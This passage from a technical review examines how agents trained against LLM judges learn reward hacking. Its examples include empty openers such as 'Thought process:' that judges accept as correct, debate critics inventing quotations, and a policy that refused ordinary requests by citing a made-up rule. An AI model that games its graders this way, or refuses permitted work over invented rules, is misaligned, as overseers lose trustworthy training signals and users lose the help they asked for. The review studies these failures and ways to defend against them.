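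The two papers also interpret falling tool calls in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues count the lower number of calls under E-GRPO as a gain in efficiency, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the decline under outcome-only training as a sign of shortcuts. The number of calls alone isn't enough to distinguish efficiency from shortcuts, because an agent makes fewer calls whether it finds the right page sooner or skips a check.

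### Rubrics that change during training

A request for a survey of recent research has no short answer and doesn't spell out what a good report should contain, so CaRR can't derive a rubric from it. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write cited reports in response to such requests. They call their method reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. It works as follows:

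1. Before training, the software searches for documents relevant to each question, and a language model uses them to write an initial rubric. These items stay in use throughout.
2. During training, the policy writes eight reports on a question. GPT-4.1 compares the reports and their search records with the existing rubric and adds a few new items. Positive items describe strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative items describe faults.
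3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each item as 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. The software discards any added item on which all eight reports score the same. It keeps up to five of the others, choosing those with the highest standard deviation.

The rubric score is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose three positive items each have a weight of 1, and a report scores 1, 1 and 0.5 on them. If the report also fully shows a fault with a weight of −1, its overall score is (2.5 − 1) / 3, or 0.5.

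Searching before writing the rubrics makes them more specific. A specific item names the benchmarks a report should mention. If an item only asks the report to discuss benchmarks, an empty or invented passage can satisfy it. A model with web search checked the items and found that 56 percent of the initial items written after searching stated specific content, compared with 22 percent of the items a model wrote from memory.

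Selecting items by standard deviation suits GRPO because an item that all eight reports satisfy can't affect their ranking. An item that four of the eight satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for marks of 0 and 1. However, an inconsistent judge also produces variation, so a vague item that it marks almost at random could look very informative. The rule also discards a negative item once no report shows the fault, so GPT-4.1 has to identify the fault again if it returns.

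### Copying and other faults

An agent can exploit a citation reward by pasting text from a page instead of writing a synthesis, which can raise its citation precision, as the copying test by Gao and colleagues showed. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying as an example of behaviour that negative rubric items can identify and suppress. This defence is plausible, but they don't report how often their policy copied or how much the negative items reduced copying.

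They offer somewhat better evidence for another fault, irrelevant code in responses. In a small experiment, they trained a model on one request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (answering questions with the help of retrieved documents). The only initial criterion was that the survey mention the first paper on the subject. Some responses contained Python code. Evolving rubrics added items that penalized irrelevant code, and the code became less common than in a run with the fixed criterion. The experiment covers a single question and a model without search tools, but it shows how the method can respond to a fault that its designers didn't foresee.

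Three smaller rewards accompany the rubric score. The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1, regardless of what the searches find. The format reward gives 0.5 for a marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one query. The citation reward uses the same 60–40 split between support and format as *DEEPRUBRIC*.

### DR Tulu results

Reinforcement learning took 70 days and about 27,000 processor hours. It raised DR Tulu's scores on all four benchmarks of long reports:

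| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA, scientific literature | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA, scholarly questions | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench, general research | 39.0 | 45.4 |

The final average was 65.6. The version of OpenAI's Deep Research available at the time, a much larger and more expensive commercial system, averaged 64.9. On ScholarQA, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 percent and recall from 51.6 to 71.6 percent.

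The comparison between types of rubric is less clear than its averages suggest. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 updates with fixed rubrics of three types. The averages were 54.8 for one general rubric, 55.6 for rubrics that a model wrote from memory and 56.7 for rubrics based on search, compared with 54.7 before training. Separating ScholarQA from the other benchmarks changes the picture:

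| Rubrics | ScholarQA | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| One general rubric for every question | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| Written from memory | 83.2 | 46.3 |
| Based on search | 82.8 | 48.0 |

All three types of rubric improved scores on ScholarQA, but none raised the average across the other three benchmarks. ScholarQA gives the most weight to citations, and the training included a citation reward, so that reward may explain part of the gain. The search-based rubrics helped mainly by avoiding the harm that the other two types caused. But 500 updates is a short run, and some scores that looked flat early on improved later. In longer runs, adding evolving items to the search-based rubrics raised scores by up to 2 points.

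A much weaker judge worked almost as well. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote and applied the rubrics, the policy averaged 58.3 after 1,000 updates, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models. The average before reinforcement learning was 54.5 when calculated from the four benchmark scores (the paper gives 53.9), so the policy improved without a stronger model's judgement. This fits the caution from Liu and colleagues that a reward model's accuracy at telling good outputs from bad may not predict how useful it is in training. With the Qwen judge, too, most of the gain came from ScholarQA, and the DeepResearchBench score rose by only 0.1 points.

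The citation reward may help keep the policy from drifting even after it stops producing improvement. In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched it off at update 650 because it had levelled off and its many judge calls slowed training. They switched it back on at update 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. They also compared two runs that started from the same point at update 650, one with the citation reward and one without. At update 1,300, the run with it averaged 60.6 and the run without it averaged 61.2, and they conclude that the rubrics drive the improvement. But this comparison ended about 2,000 updates before the main run's citation reward was switched back on, so it could not have shown a slow decline.

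Training reward was useful for following a single run, where it usually rose with benchmark scores, but not for choosing between runs with different starting points. When Shao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original Qwen3-8B without first training it on example trajectories, it got a higher training reward than the standard version but did far worse on the benchmarks. They suggest that when all the reports in a group are poor, the judge may rank them by superficial features, and that the policy may have learned preferences peculiar to GPT-4.1-mini.

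### Model judges in training and testing

If a policy trains on a model's verdicts and another model's verdicts measure its progress, a rising score can mean better reports or a better fit to what such judges like. The experiments differ in how much room they leave for this:

| Experiment | Judge in training | Judge in testing | Standard in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards, HealthBench | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Physicians' rubrics |
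| C-GRPO, search questions | DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-5-Chat | Reference answers |
| C-GRPO, research reports | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Benchmark rubrics |
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Benchmark rubrics |
| DR Tulu, HealthBench | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Physicians' rubrics |
| DR Tulu, ScholarQA | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Benchmark rubrics and citations |

The results on search questions are the most trustworthy. The test judge only has to decide whether an answer matches the reference, such as "Australian" with "Australian", and a policy can do little to influence that decision through style. C-GRPO's gains on these questions are therefore good evidence that its agents find more correct answers. Its result on reports is weaker evidence of improvement because a judge had to assess qualities such as insight and readability. The larger model rose from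 37.5 to 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 39.3 under the outcome reward.

*Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in its HealthBench evaluation. Physicians wrote the test criteria, which limits how much the policy could gain by matching the judge's biases, but GPT-4o-mini still decided whether each response met them. The paper's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, avoid most of this problem. Compared with training on ratings the judge gave without a rubric, training with rubrics produced relative gains of up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31 percent on HealthBench. The benchmarks test different abilities, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the larger one is inflated.

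Biases peculiar to GPT-4.1-mini can't easily explain all of DR Tulu's improvement. They should have helped most on ResearchQA, which the same model graded, but that score rose by 7.2 points, compared with 14.7 on HealthBench and 16.0 on ScholarQA. Changing the judge doesn't rule out biases that many language models share, such as scoring long or confident answers higher. Researchers can look for these more directly by planting a known bias in a rubric judge.

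A test judge's instructions can also make the result harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants and measured how often the cited sources supported its claims. If only a source's title was available, the judge was instructed to count it as support when the title suggested a relevant paper. This credits relevance rather than support, and many agents cite relevant sources that don't support their claims.

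Short factual questions provide a more independent check on DR Tulu. Its reinforcement learning used only requests for long reports, but an early version of the trained model also improved on three sets of questions with known answers, from an average of 58.0 to 61.3 percent. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, which requires browsing websites; accuracy there rose from 31.9 to 39.0 percent. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose only from 75.5 to 75.9 percent. The model had apparently become somewhat better at finding information, not just at writing reports that a judge would reward.

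## What sustained training against a judge does

DR Tulu's scores on short factual questions came from outside its training loop, but they were measured at only one point in an early run. Other studies have tracked a gold measure alongside the judge's score through whole training runs. They show when the two diverge and which judges' scores agree with the gold measure for longest.

### The first over-optimization curves

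Tracking quality with human graders would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then used each smaller model as the proxy reward for a policy and measured the policy's progress with the gold model.

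They optimized the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the amount of optimization by the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, the same quantity that a KL penalty limits. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

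best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting policy scores 0. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is α − β − β × ln d. With illustrative values of 0.6 for α and 0.2 for β, the slope reaches zero when ln d is 2. The gold score therefore peaks at d = 7.39, where it is 7.39 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1.48.

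| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| 144 | 12 | 1.24 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

By the last row, training has erased all of the improvement, while the proxy's score tends to keep rising roughly in line with d.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would give a third less gain than at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

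Larger proxies had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With their settings, a KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but gave no better gold score at the same distance, so it worked like stopping early. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, training a new reward model k times along the way would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. They didn't test this prediction, but it fits DeepSeek's experience with DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier needed retraining as the proof writer improved.

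Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which several of the search agents used. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

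### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with prompted judges and GRPO. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. Before GRPO, they solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from several model families. Each judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". GRPO ran for 150 to 250 updates without a KL penalty.

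There were 12 pairings of a policy with a judge. These are the results for the seven that involved the smaller policy:

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start → update 150 | Accuracy at update 150 (33% at start) | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
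| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

AUC measures discrimination. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Depth compares false-positive rates:

depth = (rate late in training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

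This measure is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before and 1 if it accepts all of them. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 27 to 86 percent, about four fifths of the possible increase.

The gold score in the earlier curves rose before it fell, but Wang found no clear early rise. The largest average gain in any pairing was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error on 200 problems. Accuracy on the training attempts improved in 11 of the 12 pairings, which could easily mislead a developer. Those attempts were sampled randomly, whereas the held-out test used the policy's most probable answer. In the four pairings that Wang checked, the policy had mostly learned to produce its most probable answer more consistently. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, the smaller policy's sampled accuracy rose by 13 points after 50 updates,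 while the accuracy of its most probable answers rose by 0.4 points.

A control experiment replaced the judge with a check against the reference answer and kept everything else the same. After 150 updates, the larger policy had gained 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 9.6. Its failure to improve under the judges was therefore due to their rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress can't be attributed entirely to the judges. But the rest of the training setup doesn't explain its losses, because its accuracy ended at about 32 percent with the reference check and fell as low as 2 percent with a judge.

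Those losses occurred because the policy found wrong answers that the judge nearly always accepted, and random errors don't explain them. Before training, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge accepted 80 percent of correct answers and 43 percent of wrong ones at Wang's threshold. The difference between those rates is a J of 0.37. If errors are random, the formula from *Rate or Fate?* predicts that the policy will improve slowly at that J.

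### The judge's ability or the capability gap

One account is that how quickly a policy learns to exploit its judge depends on the capability gap between them, so a judge far more capable than the policy should resist for longer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The other account is that only the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters.

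Wang designed the pairings to separate the two. The measure of the gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Before running the relevant experiments, Wang specified two comparisons in which the pairing with the larger gap had the less accurate judge:

| Pairing | Capability gap | Updates to reach a depth of 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
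| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In the first comparison, the policy with the larger gap to its judge reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The policy with the larger gap was also faster in the second comparison. Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC were hacked less (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between hacking and the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

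This favours the judge account but doesn't establish it. Wang's gap is the judge's AUC on another scale minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies, so the gap and the AUC largely vary together. The interval for the difference between their correlations reaches zero, and the intervals are too narrow because the same judges and policies appear in several pairings. For the speed of hacking, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

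AUC also doesn't fully predict a judge's robustness. The Llama 8B and OLMo-2 7B judges had nearly the same AUC, but the depth of hacking was 0.67 for one and 0.85 for the other. Wang tested eight candidates for a better predictor, and the best on the first eight pairings was how steeply correctness rose with the judge's score. But in a blind test on three new judges, its predictions of depth were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.10 for AUC.

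The most important untested case is a policy much more capable than its judge. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, which also suggests that the policy's size matters less than the judge. But this comparison again covers only two policies, and neither could plan an attack on the judge.

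### Debate training

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a way for a stronger policy to help a weaker judge. In debate training, the policy writes a solution as the solver and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. A frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Each role can reason in private before writing the text that the judge sees.

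The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled AIME problems. The judge could solve 67 percent of the held-out problems by itself, and the policy started slightly below that but soon surpassed it. The researchers kept the reference answers out of training, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
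|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45 percent of the gap between the ordinary judge and the true reward, but its effect after the policy's accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the judge became less and less accurate and the policy's accuracy declined, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, both stayed accurate much longer. A developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than one that reaches a peak and then declines.

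Slower training may explain part of this stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so after the same number of updates the debating policy had probably moved less far from its starting point. In the 2022 curves, moving less far delays over-optimization. A baseline slowed by the same amount would show how much the critic contributed. Slower training does not explain the higher peak as easily, but the size of that gain is uncertain. It comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, and the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

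The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and hacking came sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to the level of debate with the normal judge. This is consistent with the gap account, but it fits the judge account equally well, because weakening the judge both lowers its own accuracy and widens the gap.

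Debate also gives the critic a reason to mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this would normally happen in debate training without such restrictions. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it but left little room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, critics facing the weakened judge often made up quotations from the solution. When the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it learned slowly, although it could learn to recognise wrong solutions.

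Other debate experiments have had mixed results. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the solver's accuracy rose on easier problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Its comparison of judges is consistent with this, but the critic and judge shared a base model, so they differed little in skill. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), more rounds made judges harder to exploit, but optimizing the critic as well as the solver had no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs, where fixed critics gave no benefit. The difference may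 be because Gould and colleagues selected among finished outputs instead of training on them.

In the runs without a critic, the judge's reward rose almost as much on held-out problems as on training problems. With the true reward, the rise was much smaller on held-out problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in a judge can be exploited on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. Developers who score new questions with the same judge will therefore not detect hacking.

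### Reasoning judges and the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to have the judge reason before it gives a score. They used general chat requests, which have no reference answers. They had a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these models predicted the score directly, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning models learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before a stage of reinforcement learning.

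The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then trained policies against the judges for up to 1,200 updates and had the gold judge score the results.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
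| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Followed a similar pattern |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Followed a similar pattern |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In every row, the policies earned nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them. Agreement on a fixed test set barely predicted the gold score. The 4B judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning and the 8B judge that hadn't were equally accurate, but training against them gave opposite results. Rubrics raised agreement slightly, but neither they nor a KL penalty kept the gold score from declining.

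One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. The gold judge's scores had nevertheless indicated that the reasoning judges solved the problem, and the gold judge still accepted these refusals after the researchers repeatedly changed its instructions to warn against them.

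The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment and judges pairs of answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs used similar tactics and scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. Two policies based on Qwen models didn't reach this level, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

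The imitation stage probably explains the results in the table. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning is likely to copy its weaknesses too, and outputs that exploit them will score high with both. Without imitation, the policy found weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, and the gold score showed this. The rising gold score in the last two rows was therefore a sign that the gold judge had failed as a check.

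A stronger judge can catch a weaker judge's mistakes, but it isn't an independent measure of correctness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found shared blind spots even without imitation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own GSM8K answers and trained on its preferences with DPO. It accepted 72 percent of its answers before training and 94 percent afterward, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers before that training and 77 percent afterward. Requiring unanimous approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still let 55 percent of them through. When Zhou used that panel as the reward, a larger judge outside it became even easier to fool.

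Wrong answers that fool one judge don't always fool another. Wang had a Llama judge rescore wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers from runs with the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it, and answers from runs with the larger ones only partly did. The policy's accuracy in Zhou's experiment was also artificially low, because the answer format discouraged reasoning. Zhou points out that the judge's acceptance rate can exceed true accuracy by at most 1 minus the accuracy. When a policy of the same size could reason normally, its accuracy was 84 percent and the acceptance rate was only 9 points higher.

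Zhou's most effective defence was to have the judge write its own answer before assessing the policy's. This cut the false-positive rate from 72 to 1 percent, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing that answer. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In a coding test, committing to a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse. The defence also didn't make the policy more accurate.

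### From arithmetic and chat to search agents

How far these results apply to a search agent depends mostly on what its judge can check against.

| Judge's task | What the judge can check against | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the final answer with a reference | The correct answer | Low |
| Decide whether a page supports a claim | The page | Moderate |
| Rate a query or a reasoning step | The trajectory so far | High |
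| Score a long report | A rubric, sometimes with sources | High |

The first case differs most from the GSM8K experiments, where judges had no reference. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a judge decided whether a search agent's answer meant the same as the labelled one, and the average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70 over 420 updates. That increase is much more likely to be real than the rise in acceptance that Wang measured. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also trained a search agent with a judge that saw the correct answer, but it still describes the reward as noisy, and it used a different, stronger judge for evaluation. To discourage answers from memory, it gave positive reward only if the agent had made at least two successful tool calls, although an agent could satisfy this rule with two pointless searches.

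Judging reports is closest to the chat experiment, since neither task has a single correct answer. The best counterexample is DR Tulu, whose benchmark scores rose over more than 3,000 updates. It used evolving rubrics and a citation reward, so its target changed during training, unlike in the chat experiment.

CW-GRPO ran for 200 updates without obvious hacking, which is a short test by comparison. Wang's weaker judges failed well before 200 updates, but the refusal trick in the chat experiment increased sharply only after 700 to 1,000. Update counts aren't directly comparable because batch sizes and learning rates differ, but 200 updates without obvious hacking are still weak evidence about a run of 2,000. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate websites and other software, lists keeping judges robust under sustained training as an open problem. One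 partial remedy it describes is training the reward model on trajectories from the current policy.

The two defences would also need changes. Answering a hard search question itself could take a judge dozens of searches. For a citation, it could instead write down the date that the page gives for Tarnholm's railway before reading the agent's claim. In a debate, the critic could quote the line that gives 1847, and simple code could confirm that the quotation appears on the page. That would block invented quotations like those that fooled the weakened judge in mathematics, but not genuine quotations taken out of context. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Zhou tested these ideas on search agents.

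## Which of a judge's flaws get exploited and how to find them first

A judge can accept responses that contain no answer, even when it is given the correct answer and only has to compare the response with it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with its reference answer. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model replied with only "Thought Process:" 94 percent of the time and with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3 percent of the time. The judge rated about 90 percent of the responses correct.

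### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases that normally open a solution, such as "Solution" and "Thought process:". They used five sets of questions, from grade-school arithmetic to general reasoning. The judges again had the reference answers, so every acceptance was an error.

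| Judge | Average accepted | Highest for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge can do well on average and still have a serious flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected most of these responses overall, but it accepted a blank space 57.7 percent of the time on the competition problems in MATH.

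Newer judges are not always safer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 empty or manipulative responses on 471 mathematics problems. The 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B rejected nearly all of the responses but accepted a lone "{" on 84.7 percent of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each of the 14 at most 1.5 percent of the time.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the best balance of accuracy and resistance, and the largest ones accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and approves without properly checking the response. The results of removing the question from the judge's instructions support this idea. The 72-billion-parameter judge then accepted no empty responses to grade-school problems, down from 87.6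 percent, and its rate on MATH fell from 78.7 to 2.8 percent. The rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. For a short factual answer, such as the year of Tarnholm's railway, a developer could probably leave the question out.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not work reliably. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

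### The repaired judge

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of it. For 20,000 of the questions in an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence wrong. A typical example contains only the statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average." They added these examples, which included none of the ten test responses, to the original set and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000.

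| 7-billion-parameter judge | Average accepted | Highest | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained with the 20,000 first sentences too | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training as an answer checker produced most of the average improvement, but the extra examples mattered more for the worst cases. On general reasoning questions, for instance, they cut acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9 to 2.0 percent. They didn't make the judge noticeably worse at grading real answers.

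These tests all use fixed responses, and the paper does not report training a policy against the repaired judge. A policy that can no longer earn reward with an opener might find another way to earn it, such as a confident wrong answer. In the experiments on process reward models, the Qwen model resisted a search for harmful strings, yet a policy still learned to exploit it completely.

Blocking known phrases is an even weaker fix. Zhao and colleagues quickly found new ones by searching a collection of 1.5 million sentences and words for text similar to the known openers. GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of the grade-school problems.

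### Exposure

A judge may accept many kinds of empty answer, but training can reinforce only the kinds that the policy produces. Lyu and colleagues therefore predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per update × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that fit a pattern. Exposure is therefore the number of responses with that pattern that should earn a reward in one update, at the start of training. Here are two patterns with rounded figures, in training that uses 256 responses per update:

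| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer | 2% | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Claims that the answer follows from known theorems | 1% | 0.9 | 2.3 |

A test of the judge alone would single out the second pattern. Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, math problems with whole-number answers, and seven judges that saw the reference answers. Their 14 patterns included single symbols, random characters, fake system messages and "Thought process:". On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for exploitation to start within a run of 300 updates.

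They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these amounts across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then measured propensity on 4,000 responses and each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems, and recorded the exposures before reinforcement learning began.

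A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in 6 runs, and the one with the highest propensity was first in 2. In five runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

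The false-positive rate was almost as good as exposure at the broader task of predicting which patterns the policy would exploit at all, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.974. A developer who can test only the judge can therefore still learn a lot about which patterns the policy is likely to exploit.

In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would normally expect. Six further runs used only two patterns each, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the data. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted that one pattern would be exploited, while either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. In all six runs, the exploited pattern was the one predicted by exposure.

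Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will start. The main runs fit the formula

ln(update) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

Exploitation is estimated to start at update 88 for an exposure of 3.1 and at update 119 for an exposure of 2.3. In the six further runs, it started at 62 to 73 percent of the estimated update, so a developer should treat the estimate as optimistic.

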